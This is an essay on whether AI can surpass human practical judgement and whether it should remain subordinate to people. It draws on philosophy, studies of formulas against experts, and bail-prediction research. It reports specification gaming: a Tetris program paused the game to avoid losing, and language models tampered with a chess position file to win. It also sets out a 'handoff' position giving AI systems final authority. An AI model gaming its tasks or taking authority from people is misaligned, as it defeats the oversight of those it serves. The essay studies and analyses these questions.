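# Whether machines can surpass human practical judgement, and whether they should remain subordinate to it

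## What practical judgement is and what it would mean to surpass it

Practical judgement is deciding what to do in a particular case, as distinct from working out what is true. Doctors use it to choose a treatment, judges to set a sentence, and parents to pick a school. AI systems now do parts of this work, which raises the questions of whether they could do all of it better than people and, if so, whether people should keep authority over them. The answers depend on what practical judgement involves and what "better" means, and people often disagree about both even when they agree about what AI systems can do.

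### Theoretical and practical reason

Philosophers divide reasoning into theoretical and practical. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, describe practical reason as the capacity to settle, by reflection, what one is to do. On one common account, theoretical reasoning concerns matters of fact, such as why something happened or what will happen next, while practical reasoning concerns which of several possible actions a person ought to choose. Wallace and Kiesewetter think a different contrast is arguably better. Norms apply to beliefs too, since evidence can make a belief right or wrong to hold. Both kinds of reasoning therefore involve weighing reasons, but theoretical reasoning is about reasons for belief and practical reasoning is about reasons for action.

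Theoretical and practical reasoning also differ in what they produce. Theoretical reasoning changes beliefs, which should be given up if they don't match the world. Practical reasoning changes intentions, which people act on to make the world match them. Someone who intends to go shopping on Wednesday does not drop the plan on noticing that the shopping is still undone. Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning ends. On a narrow view, it ends with a belief about what one ought to do, while on broader views it also includes forming the intention or even acting. On the narrow view, a machine that reliably reaches the correct verdict has done all the practical reasoning. On the broader views, any adviser, human or artificial, leaves the last step to the person who has to act.

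### Four tasks and one patient

A patient might have to decide whether to have an operation. The operation gives a 60% chance of living five more years and a 40% chance of dying within weeks. Without it, the patient will live about two years.

Someone has to predict results, here by finding out whether 60% is the right figure for this patient or only the average in a hospital's records. Someone has to choose means, such as the surgeon, the date, the drugs beforehand, or the care that would make two years comfortable. Someone also has to weigh values, deciding how much an extra year counts against a two-in-five risk of dying almost at once. Last, the patient may have to adopt or revise ends, which are the things a person acts for. A patient who always wanted to live as long as possible may find, when faced with this choice, that what matters now is being at a daughter's wedding in eighteen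 months.

These tasks overlap in practice (nobody can choose means without predicting something), but it helps to keep them apart, because the arithmetic of the case covers only some of them. Counting death within weeks as zero, the operation offers 0.6 × 5 = 3 expected years, against 2 without it. That looks decisive and is not. Expected utility theory, the standard mathematical account of rational choice, tells people to maximise the probability-weighted value of the outcomes to them, and years are only one thing that might have value. Write u(2) and u(5) for what two years and five years are worth to the patient, with early death again at zero. The operation is the better choice when

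0.6 × u(5) > u(2)

or, in words, when two years are worth less than 60% as much as five. For a patient who counts every year equally they are worth 40% as much, and the operation wins. For a patient who values years by their square root, so that each further year adds less than the one before, they are worth about 63% as much, and declining wins. The patient with the wedding to attend might say 90%. None of these people has made a mistake in the sums.

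Attitudes to risk complicate matters further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason notes that some people attach more importance to avoiding bad outcomes than the classical theory does. Suppose a patient counts all years equally but gives the 60% chance of success a weight of only 0.36, its square. The patient then values the operation at 1.8 years and declines it. Defenders of the theory reply that it is flexible enough to accommodate such cases. That may be true, but accommodating more attitudes to risk leaves the theory less able to guide patients on which attitudes to have.

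### Aristotle, Hume and Kant

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* describes phronesis, usually translated as practical wisdom, as a settled ability to see what matters in a situation and act well on it. Aristotle separated it from science, because science concerns what cannot be otherwise and nobody deliberates about that. He also separated it from craft, because a craftsman who errs on purpose is better than one who cannot help it, while in matters of practical wisdom erring on purpose is worse. Practical wisdom requires knowledge of particulars, which comes only from experience, so young people can be good at geometry without being practically wise. Someone who knows that chicken is wholesome will do more for people's health than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but not which meats are light. Aristotle also distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, the ability to achieve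 whatever goal one has set. He argued that bad people can be clever but not practically wise, because wickedness distorts their view of the ends from which deliberation starts.

He left much of this unexplained, and his successors have explained it in different ways. Vaccarezza, Croce and Kristjánsson compare two models in *Phronesis (Practical Wisdom) as a Key to Moral Decision-Making*. The Jubilee Centre, a research centre on character, gives practical wisdom four functions: noticing what is ethically important, bringing emotion into line with it, keeping a picture of a good life in view, and reconciling virtues that conflict, such as honesty and compassion. The rival model, from the Aretai Centre, treats practical wisdom as a single form of ethical expertise. Its critics object that expertise is limited to a particular field, and that a person can have a skill and fail to act on it. The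 disagreement matters for machines because practice and feedback build expertise, and a machine can have plenty of both. But the Aretai model counts emotional abilities as part of the expertise, so machines would not easily meet its standard.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave reason a much smaller role in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739. He argued that we use reason to discover what causes what, but desire moves us to act, and we don't bother to learn the causes of things we don't care about. Reason is therefore "the slave of the passions". Hume thought a passion could be called unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, the fault lies in the judgement, not the passion. He accepted that it is therefore not contrary to reason for a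 man to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. On this view, neither the patient who wants two certain years nor the patient who gambles on five can be criticised as irrational, provided both have the facts right.

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant agreed that much practical reasoning works this way. A physician's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are of equal worth as instructions, since both achieve their aim. Everyone also aims at happiness, he thought, but people count different things towards it, so prudence can offer only counsel, not strict rules. But he held that some ends come from reason itself and apply to every rational being, whatever it happens to want, because rational beings exist as ends in themselves and not only as means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*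 describes the humanity that Kant told people to respect as a set of capacities, including the capacity to adopt and pursue one's own ends.

### Thin and thick rational agency

These accounts suggest two senses of rational agency, the capacity to act for reasons. In the thin sense, an agent chooses effective means to ends it already has. In the thick sense, it also assesses ends, and adopts or drops them for reasons. Hume allows only the thin sense. Aristotle and Kant both require the thick sense, though they disagree about where good ends come from.

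AI research has mostly worked with the thin sense. In *Philosophy of AI*, Müller cites a classical definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, and classes it as an instrumental notion in the tradition of decision theory. A system could far surpass people by that definition whether its goal was to heal patients or to poison them.

The line between the two senses is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Even Hume accepts that information changes what people want, since his longing for a fruit stops once he is convinced that it tastes bad. His followers go further and criticise a desire when it damages the same person's more important ones. A machine with only thin agency could help the patient in both ways, and much of what people call wisdom about ends may consist only of such help.

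According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason, many philosophers read the rule "take the means to your ends" as a demand for consistency, which people can meet by taking the means or by giving up the end. A patient who wants to live as long as possible but refuses the surgery this requires can become consistent by consenting to it or by ceasing to want the longest possible life. The rule does not determine which, so something beyond thin rationality has to, even if it is only a stronger desire.

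### What a machine could do better for the patient

Machines could surpass human judgement most easily in prediction. A patient who counts all years equally should have the operation whenever the chance of success is above 40%, because 0.4 × 5 = 2. If a statistical model showed that this patient's chance was 35% rather than 60%, the decision would change, and the hospital could test the model against what happened to earlier patients. Much the same is true of choosing means once someone has fixed the aim. Nothing in Aristotle, Hume or Kant rules out a machine that predicts outcomes and chooses means better than any surgeon.

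Dispute starts with the weighing of values. A machine might learn from the patient's own answers what a year is worth to that patient, perhaps more consistently than the patient could state it. Whether it could work out what a year *ought* to be worth is a separate question, and on Hume's view that question may have no answer. Groff and Symons, in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, think that it has one and that machines cannot reach it. They imagine a system that has learned from examples of respect for the individual and examples of fairness across a population, and must then allot scarce medical resources. It would need further examples to learn which principle should prevail, and perhaps another ranking above that. They argue that practical wisdom follows no rule that anyone could write down or train into a machine. The systems they describe are chatbots from around 2022,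 so their account of what machine learning can do needs newer evidence. Their claim that no such rule exists would apply to later systems too, provided Aristotle is right.

Adopting ends is the most contested task. Kantians think it belongs to the patient, so a machine that adopted an end for the patient would take something away from them, however good the end. *Kant's Moral Philosophy* also sets a very high bar for an artificial moral person. Such a system would have to see itself as able to go beyond its instructions and as bound by standards it imposes on itself, and the entry says nobody is close to building one. But this tests how a system conceives of itself, and a system that failed could still give the patient excellent advice about which ends to adopt.

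### Three standards for "better"

Suppose three advisers each see the same thousand patients, who all face this choice. The first is a survival model that recommends whichever option gives the most expected years of life. The second is a program that imitates a panel of the hospital's senior surgeons, who dislike losing patients during surgery and so advise against operating. The third is a family doctor who asks what each patient wants the time for and advises accordingly.

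Under an outcome standard, people judge decisions by results that they can check afterwards. The standard needs many cases, since one death does not show that one decision was wrong. In an example from Judith Thomson, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on practical reason, someone turns on an office light to read by and, through coincidences nobody could have foreseen, sets off a dangerous flash next door. Turning on the light was still rational. Someone also has to choose which outcome to measure. By total years lived, the survival model does better, with about 3,000 years against 2,000 if nobody has the operation. By the number of patients alive after one year, declining the operation does better, with 1,000 against 600, but after four years operating does better, with 600 against none.

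Agreement with experts is a suitable test of judgement when no later result can show who was right. The idea behind it is old. Aristotle advised attending to the unproved opinions of experienced people no less than to demonstrations, because experience has taught them to see correctly. A machine that imitates experts does best on this test, while one with better judgement than the surgeons would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. The test can therefore show that a machine has matched experts, but not that it has surpassed them.

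Decisions can also be judged by the quality of the reasons behind them. Aristotle argued that a person who reaches the right action through a false premise has not deliberated well. The family doctor does best by this standard, at least with patients who want something other than the longest life, and provided that the doctor's survival figures are sound. The standard's weakness is that someone has to grade the reasons, and graders can mistake a fluent explanation for a good one. A claim that machines now decide better than doctors could therefore be true by one of these three standards and false by the other two.

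### Three questions and five positions

Writers on this subject tend to treat three questions as one: whether machines can surpass people, whether people could keep such machines subordinate, and whether they should. Machines are subordinate if people can still direct, correct, overrule or switch them off. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Chess programs beat every human player, and anyone can turn one off. A system with mediocre judgement might be very hard to stop if copies of it ran on thousands of computers. Nor does greater knowledge settle who should be in charge. Clients instruct lawyers who know far more law than they do, and few people find that strange, though many share the worry Aristotle raised that it would be strange for a lesser form of wisdom to rule a greater one.

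Five positions dominate the argument:

- Machines can surpass human practical judgement, because none of its tasks is in principle beyond them.
- Machines calculate but do not judge, so success at prediction and planning is no sign of practical wisdom.
- Some choices are hard in the philosopher Ruth Chang's sense, with options on a par (neither is better, and they are not equally good), and only a person can settle them, by commitment.
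- Humanists hold that taking part in decisions has value for people beyond the quality of the decisions, so some should stay in human hands.
- Advocates of a handoff would give AI systems the final say over most high-stakes decisions, on the ground that the systems would decide better and, some add, would have better ends.

These are not all rivals. A humanist can grant that machines decide better, and an advocate of a handoff has to.

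## The case that machines can surpass human judgement

The evidence that machines can predict better than experts is older than modern AI. Most of the early "machines" were formulas that anyone could work out on paper. Since the 1950s, psychologists have compared experts' predictions about people with those of simple formulas that use the same facts, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. People who think machines can surpass human judgement start from this record. They add that nothing limits machines to the human level of ability, and that a machine might learn even moral competence from experience.

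### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinical prediction, in which an expert considers the facts and forms an overall judgement, with statistical prediction, in which a formula combines them. He reviewed studies comparing the two and found that formulas predicted better from information such as test scores and grades. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, published twenty-five years later, Dawes looked for a study in which experts had beaten a formula that used the same recorded facts, and found none.

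One of Dawes's examples comes from the University of Oregon, where a committee rated applicants to the graduate programme in psychology and the faculty later rated the students. The committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula that combined test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college reached 0.38, even on students not used to fit it. Dawes then put the three measures on a common scale and added them up, which gave 0.48. The committee's figure comes from only 23 of the 111 students, so the exact gap is unreliable.

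Larger reviews also favour formulas. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and concluded that formulas were almost always equal or superior to experts. A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average in studies of health and behaviour. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. This advantage is modest, but a formula costs almost nothing to run compared with hiring an expert.

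Dawes explained the results by saying that people are good at picking out the facts that matter but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features, and then gave an overall rating of severity. The ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

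Critics said average results might hide a few outstanding experts. Dawes answered with a study of 29 clinical psychologists who tried to tell psychosis from neurosis using the results of a personality test. Only five beat a formula that gave every score equal weight, and none beat one fitted to the actual diagnoses. Other critics said the researchers had picked the wrong experts, and Dawes replied that nobody had produced better ones. A university dean complained that a correlation of 0.4 instead of 0.2 was only twice nothing. Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had given a reason to think the other 84% was predictable.

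### How a model of a judge can beat the judge

The formulas at Oregon used facts about the students. Researchers have also built formulas by studying only the experts, and these too tend to beat the experts they copy.

Suppose a judge rates applicants, and someone fits a formula to her ratings. The formula captures her consistent policy, meaning the weight she usually gives to each fact. Her actual ratings stray from the policy when she is tired, say, or when the previous applicant was unusually good. Put everything on a standard scale, and write P for the policy's score and R for her rating. If her ratings correlate 0.8 with her policy, then

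R = 0.8P + 0.6e

where e is everything in her ratings that the policy leaves out. (The 0.6 is there because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.) Now suppose the policy correlates 0.5 with the outcome, and e has nothing to do with the outcome. The correlation between her ratings and the outcome is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.40

The formula gives the same score to the same facts every time, so its correlation with outcomes stays at the full 0.5. It explains 25% of the variation in outcomes, while her own judgements explain 16%, even though everything in the formula came from her.

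The zero in that sum depends on the assumption that her departures from her own policy are pure noise, which may be wrong. She may mark an applicant up because she knows that his grades fell during a term of illness, which the formula omits. If e has a correlation of c with the outcome, her ratings correlate 0.40 + 0.6c with it, and she predicts it better than the formula does once c is above about 0.17. Whether a model outperforms the judge it imitates therefore depends on how much she knows that the formula omits, which only a comparison with real outcomes can show.

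In most of the comparisons Dawes collected, the models were more accurate than the people. The one published exception he knew of was a study in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the models of their judgements were right 72% of the time. When another psychologist rescaled some badly skewed financial ratios and rebuilt the models, 72% of the models were more accurate than the officers they modelled. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were right 80% of the time.

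Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan also tested whether the models succeed because they extract the judge's expertise. They kept the direction in which each fact counted (higher grades count in favour, for instance) but chose the weights at random. The table gives correlations with the true outcome in the five studies that Dawes reports. The last column covers formulas fitted to outcomes and then tested on new cases.

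| Prediction task | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
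| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own. Consistency helped, but the judges' particular weights added little beyond showing whether each fact counted for or against, because formulas with quite different weights often give similar answers. For example, if X and Y are unrelated measures on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.8.

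So an AI system trained on human decisions can surpass the people it learns from, but only up to a limit. In the worked example, the model can never do better than 0.5, because it copies the flaws in the judge's policy along with its strengths. Similarly, a program trained on surgeons who all overestimate the same danger will overestimate it too, and more consistently than they do. To improve further, a system needs to learn from outcomes.

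### Judges and bail

Bail decisions offer a much larger test of learning from outcomes. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on past cases to predict this, then simulated what would have happened if its predictions had determined who went to jail. In one simulation, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate. In another, the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

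The main difficulty is that researchers see outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. These defendants may be a poor guide to how the jailed ones would have behaved if released, because judges know things that the records omit. Suppose two men have identical records. The judge releases one, whose family has come to court, and jails the other, who has muttered threats at a witness. An algorithm trained on the released man's good behaviour will underestimate the danger from the jailed man.

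Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the more or less random assignment of cases to judges, which means that different judges should see similar defendants on average. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour after release is on record, and remove the 10 whom the algorithm ranks as most dangerous. They can then compare crime among the remaining 80 with crime among the strict judge's 80. If the algorithm's 80 commit fewer crimes, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge, and researchers have not had to guess what a jailed person would have done.

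But this comparison tests only the choice of which additional defendants to jail. Cutting the jailing rate by 41.9% would mean releasing many people whom judges had jailed, and their behaviour must be estimated from that of other defendants. The headline figures are therefore less certain than the finding that judges release some defendants whom an algorithm could have identified as dangerous. The figures also come from simulations, and real judges might ignore an algorithm's advice or follow it selectively.

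Judges may also care about things other than the total amount of crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that every category of crime fell in their results, including violent crime, and that these gains were possible while reducing racial disparities. This makes it harder to argue that the judges did worse on total crime because they were doing better on another measure.

### Why the human level need not be a ceiling

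A bail algorithm does one narrow job, but the general argument for machine superiority is that machines could surpass people at any kind of judgement. The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should eventually be able to match it. If they match it by a method they can extend, they will be able to go beyond it. Having children reliably produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't extend the method to produce something much cleverer. Machine learning looks extendable, because engineers can improve the training procedure or run more of it, and there is no obvious reason for the gains to stop at the human level.

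In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom adds physical reasons. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer processors run at billions of cycles a second. A computer can also be larger than a brain, which has to fit inside a skull. Engineers can copy a trained system in full, whereas each new doctor has to go through medical school.

These arguments make it hard to believe in a fixed ceiling, but speed and size help less with some parts of practical judgement than with others. Feedback on many decisions arrives slowly. Dawes pointed out that it would take at least 20 years to find out whether an admissions committee had picked people who would flourish in their profession. A faster processor wouldn't shorten the wait. Machines could still gain by learning from millions of old cases at once, but only where somebody kept good records.

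In *Engineered wisdom for learning machines*, Karlan and Allen (2022) were sceptical that algorithms would soon make better decisions than people ever could. They describe practical wisdom as breadth of knowledge and skill together with an awareness of one's own limits, and their opening example is a system that lacked that awareness. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a highway. Its neural network had been trained on more driving than any person could see in a lifetime, but it never classified her as a pedestrian, and the car never tried to avoid her.

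A single crash can't show whether the car drove worse than people do, and the technology has changed since 2018. But the crash does show that a system with vast experience can still fail in a case an ordinary driver would find easy. Karlan and Allen also hold, however, that practical wisdom consists entirely of components that psychologists can measure. They meant this as an account of what people can achieve. If they are right, this helps the case for machines, since engineers can measure the same components in a machine and train it to improve them. For instance, they can check whether a system is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence.

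### Whether a machine could learn morality

The philosopher Peter Railton's work suggests that even a moral sense could be learned from data. In *Moral Learning* (2017), he argues that people acquire moral understanding through the same general kinds of learning that teach them their way around a building. Infants learn how different people behave, who helps and who hinders, and how an action will affect others as well as themselves. Railton thinks this can explain moral development without a special inborn faculty. It can also explain how people come to criticise the norms of their own community, which would be puzzling if they merely absorbed them.

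If Railton is right, a machine with powerful enough learning and the right experience might develop moral competence too. This bears on Groff and Symons's claim that practical wisdom follows no rule that anyone could write down or train into a machine. People don't learn kindness from a written rule either. They meet many cases and become sensitive to what matters in them, and neural networks also learn from many cases. The weak point in the comparison is feedback. A child who hurts a friend sees the friend cry and usually minds. A machine needs some signal to teach it the same lesson, and if that signal is people's approval, it may learn to please them rather than to be kind.

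Human feedback also carries human mistakes. Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, treats this as a reason to want artificial moral agents. Science and public argument correct the biases of individuals, but asking more people can't correct a bias that everyone shares. Similarly, averaging in the model of the judge removed her noise but left her policy's errors in place. Gudmunsen thinks a system with its own values could give people an outside view to check theirs against. Machines could improve on human moral judgement this way, though people would still need some way to tell a correction from a new mistake.

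### From better prediction to better decisions

The evidence that machines can surpass human judgement is strongest for prediction, but better predictions do not always lead to better decisions. For the patient choosing between a risky operation and two certain years, the chance of success needed to justify operating was 40% if the patient counted every year equally, about 63% if they valued years by their square root, and 90% if they had a wedding to attend. If a model corrects the hospital's estimate from 60% to 70%, only the square-root patient should change their decision, because only their threshold lies between the two estimates.

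Better prediction helps more directly with choosing means, because once someone has fixed the aim, picking the best means is largely a matter of predicting what each option would do and comparing the results. Dawes insisted that formulas could not replace experts in deciding what to look for, since people had to choose which facts went into the formulas. That limit has weakened, because neural networks now find patterns in raw data that people miss. But the aim still has to be measurable. The Oregon formulas, for example, beat the committee at predicting what the faculty would later think of a student, which is not quite the same as finding people who will make good psychologists.

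Prediction can help even when a decision requires weighing values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Dawes describes how two researchers, Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, asked policymakers what they wanted from a bullet. The policymakers wanted it to stop people from firing back, cause few serious injuries and not endanger bystanders. The researchers then had ballistics experts score the available bullets on each criterion. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each criterion should matter, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal weights. The bullet with the best score was better at stopping people than the one in use and less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it.

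The new bullet was better than the old one in every respect, so people could agree it was an improvement without settling their argument about values. The bail study's two main results are similar. Crime can fall without more jailing, or jailing can fall without more crime, and people who disagree about how bad jail is can welcome both. Many real decisions can probably be improved in this way, and good prediction can help people find the improvements. Once those have been made, the remaining choices involve trade-offs. Eight of the Denver bullets could not be improved on in one respect without a loss in another, and any set of weights would have led to one of those eight. Equal weights led to a particular bullet, but the analysis gave no reason to think that equal weights were correct.

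A machine that modelled people, as the formulas modelled judges, could certainly be more consistent than they are, but it might not find the correct weights. With the judges, researchers could check against outcomes that departures from their usual policy were mostly noise. When a patient who has always put long life first suddenly turns down an operation, no later result can show whether that was a lapse or a change of mind. A model that treated the refusal as noise might overrule the patient's most considered choice.

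There is even less evidence that machines can adopt and revise ends. Gudmunsen sees no barrier in principle to machines responding to moral reasons, and argues that they would not need to be conscious to do so. But on this account, most designed systems either fail to respond adequately to moral reasons or do so only by deferring to others' moral judgements, so their ends are not their own. Gudmunsen proposes letting artificial agents evolve instead of designing them, but nobody has yet shown that this works.

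In *Do androids dream of normative endorsement?*, Podschwadek (2017) argues that an agent endorses a moral rule only if it can reflect on its reasons and could have decided otherwise. A machine that could endorse rules in this sense could also find them incomplete or inconsistent and stop following them. Engineers could prevent this by building the machine to always obey the rules, but it would then be carrying out the engineers' ends, however well, rather than judging ends itself. By this argument, a machine that surpasses people at judging ends can't be guaranteed to keep the ends it was given.

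## The case that machines calculate but do not judge

Many philosophers and some computer scientists accept that formulas predict better than experts but deny that machines judge. They say that predicting what will happen is calculation, while deciding what to do takes something more, which machines lack. They disagree about what that is. Some say it is skill that no rule can capture, and others say it is human experience, a concern for the truth, a sense of what is worth doing, or moral feeling.

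These critics also make two kinds of claim, one about performance and one about what judgement is. Some say that machines, because of what they lack, will decide badly in at least some cases. Others say that a machine could advise every patient facing a risky operation as well as the best doctor does and still not be judging. Experiments that measure how well machines decide can refute only the first kind of claim.

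### Skill and rules

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began criticising AI in the 1960s, when many researchers were trying to write out human knowledge as facts and rules. His argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) was roughly this:

- Skilled people do not act by following rules, even unconsciously.
- Computers can only follow rules.
- So computers cannot do everything that skilled people do.

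Dreyfus accepted that beginners follow rules. A new driver changes gear at a set speed, but an experienced driver goes by the feel of the car and the road. He also thought no list of rules could cover everyday life, because nobody can say in advance which facts will matter. Someone betting on a horse race usually looks at past results, but the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner may matter more.

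Kant made a related argument that people need judgement to tell whether a rule applies to a case. A second rule could help, but applying it would also take judgement, so at some point people must judge without a rule. In Kim and Schönecker's *Kant and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the philosopher Dieter Schönecker denies that machines can have practical reason, but he is not ready to defend this argument as a way to show it. He says that what feels like judging without a rule might be a quick, unconscious weighing of considerations, which could follow rules.

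Dreyfus's claim was about performance, and chess was one of its first tests. In 1965 he reported that a ten-year-old had beaten a well-known program. He thought good players see at once which part of the board matters, while programs have to count out possible moves, which multiply too quickly. A program beat Dreyfus in 1967. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second. Today no human player has a realistic chance against the best programs.

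AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It then beat a leading conventional program while examining only about a thousandth as many positions, because its neural network picked out the promising moves. Dreyfus may therefore have been right about how masters play but wrong to think that computers couldn't play that way. A computer follows rules for arithmetic when it runs a neural network, but nobody writes down the rules of good strategy. The skill lies in millions of numbers that training has adjusted.

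Common sense took longer, and attempts to write it down as facts and rules made slow progress, much as Dreyfus expected. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed testing programs with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the program has to say what is too big. In a 2016 contest the best entry did little better than guessing. By 2019 language models were answering about 90% of such questions correctly, and the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 rarely get them wrong. But Levesque, quoted in *Where lies the grail?* (Hasselberger and Lott, 2023), thought that people need common sense mainly in situations unlike any they have seen before. Language models learn from so much text that few of these questions may have been unlike anything they had seen.

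Dreyfus accepted in the 1990s that neural networks avoided his objection to written rules, but he still doubted that they would generalise as people do without something like human bodies and needs. More recently, Groff and Symons predicted that machines' moral ability will stop at the level of a nice teenager. Nice teenagers want to do right and manage it in routine situations, but they often can't tell when a rule should give way. They may know that lying and hurting people are both wrong, but not know what to do when the truth would hurt a friend. Researchers could test this prediction by giving such conflicts to machines and to adults, if they could agree on which answers were wise.

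### A sense of what is worth doing

Hasselberger and Lott think that AI researchers often misunderstand common sense by treating it as knowledge of how the world works. They imagine a cook who goes on making an excellent omelette while his house burns down. He may know perfectly well what fire does, but he fails to see that the omelette no longer matters. Their argument is:

- To act intelligently, people have to decide whether, when and why to do something, given everything else that matters in the situation and in their lives.
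- Deciding this takes a grasp of what is worthwhile as well as skill at completing tasks.
- So a system that only completes tasks lacks human practical intelligence, however well it completes them.

This grasp also affects how people choose means. Selling a wedding ring would pay for the eggs, but hardly anyone who runs out of eggs considers it. Some ends are too vague to pursue until someone makes them more definite. A person who wants to host a good party has to work out what would make this party good, and does so partly by choosing the guests and the food. Hasselberger and Lott argue that giving a machine more skills would not solve the problem, because the machine would still have to judge which skill suited the situation.

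They take no position on whether anyone could build a wise machine, but they say that systems built for a single task fail in ways that people don't. AlphaZero would go on playing if the building around it caught fire. Another program, meant to master the video game Tetris, learned to avoid losing by pausing the game.

General-purpose systems have partly changed this. If asked what the cook should do, a current chatbot will say that he should get out of the house. But answering a question about a fire is easier than noticing one while busy with something else, and some newer systems have repeated the Tetris program's mistake. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a strong chess program. Some, including OpenAI's o1-preview, tried to win by altering the file that recorded the position. Such a model could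 probably have explained why this was cheating, just as the cook could have explained what fire does. The experiment shows that being able to say what matters does not guarantee acting on it. It can't show that these models have no grasp of what a game is for, since people cheat at chess too.

### Reckoning and judgement

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought that machines lack a certain relationship to the world. In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the ideas in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he used "reckoning" for the calculative rationality at which computers excel. By judgement he meant deliberation that is fair-minded, ethically committed and suited to the situation. His argument can be put this way:

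- To judge, one has to hold one's thoughts answerable to the world, which means telling how things are from how one represents them, and caring about the difference.
- Machines work with representations whose accuracy matters to the people who use them but not to the machines.
- So machines reckon and do not judge.

Suppose a patient's record gives his age as 8 when he is 80. A program that calculates drug doses from the record will recommend a child's dose. A nurse who sees an old man in the bed will know the record is wrong, because she is thinking about the man and uses the record only to learn about him. Engineers could add a check for mistaken ages, but Smith would say that still only the engineers cared whether the record was accurate.

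The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell defends Smith's view in a tribute to him, *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. She counts AI systems' gold medals in mathematics competitions and their ability to write complex code as reckoning. Chatbots talk about their beliefs and desires, but in her view they have none, because they have no self for which anything is at stake. She also says that AI systems, however much training they have, still can't deal reliably with "everything else". The phrase comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum of everything in the world, opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors.

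This claim is hard to test as it stands. Whenever a machine masters a task, a critic can decide that the task needed only reckoning. To make a testable prediction, critics would have to say in advance which tasks need judgement. Smith feared that people would rely on reckoning systems in situations that call for judgement, which suggests he expected bad results, but readers can't tell from his definition which situations those are.

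*Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment* (Pamuk, 2023) objects that Smith's conception of judgement is highly idealised and gives less guidance on where to use AI than he suggests. People often fall short of it. An official who stamps forms without thinking about the applicants, for example, is not judging in Smith's sense. If a machine made fewer mistakes with the forms, the official's unused capacity for judgement would be a poor reason to prefer the official.

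### Human experience

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, rested his case on what people ought to do, not on what computers would fail to do. In 1966 he published an account of ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Some psychiatrists hoped that such programs would soon treat patients. This alarmed him, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued roughly as follows:

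- People come to understand one another by living human lives, in which they grow up in families, fall ill, love others and know that they will die.
- Computers don't live such lives, so they can't understand people in this way.
- Nobody should make certain decisions about people, such as those of judges and therapists, without this understanding.
- So people should not give those decisions to computers, even if computers are able to make them.

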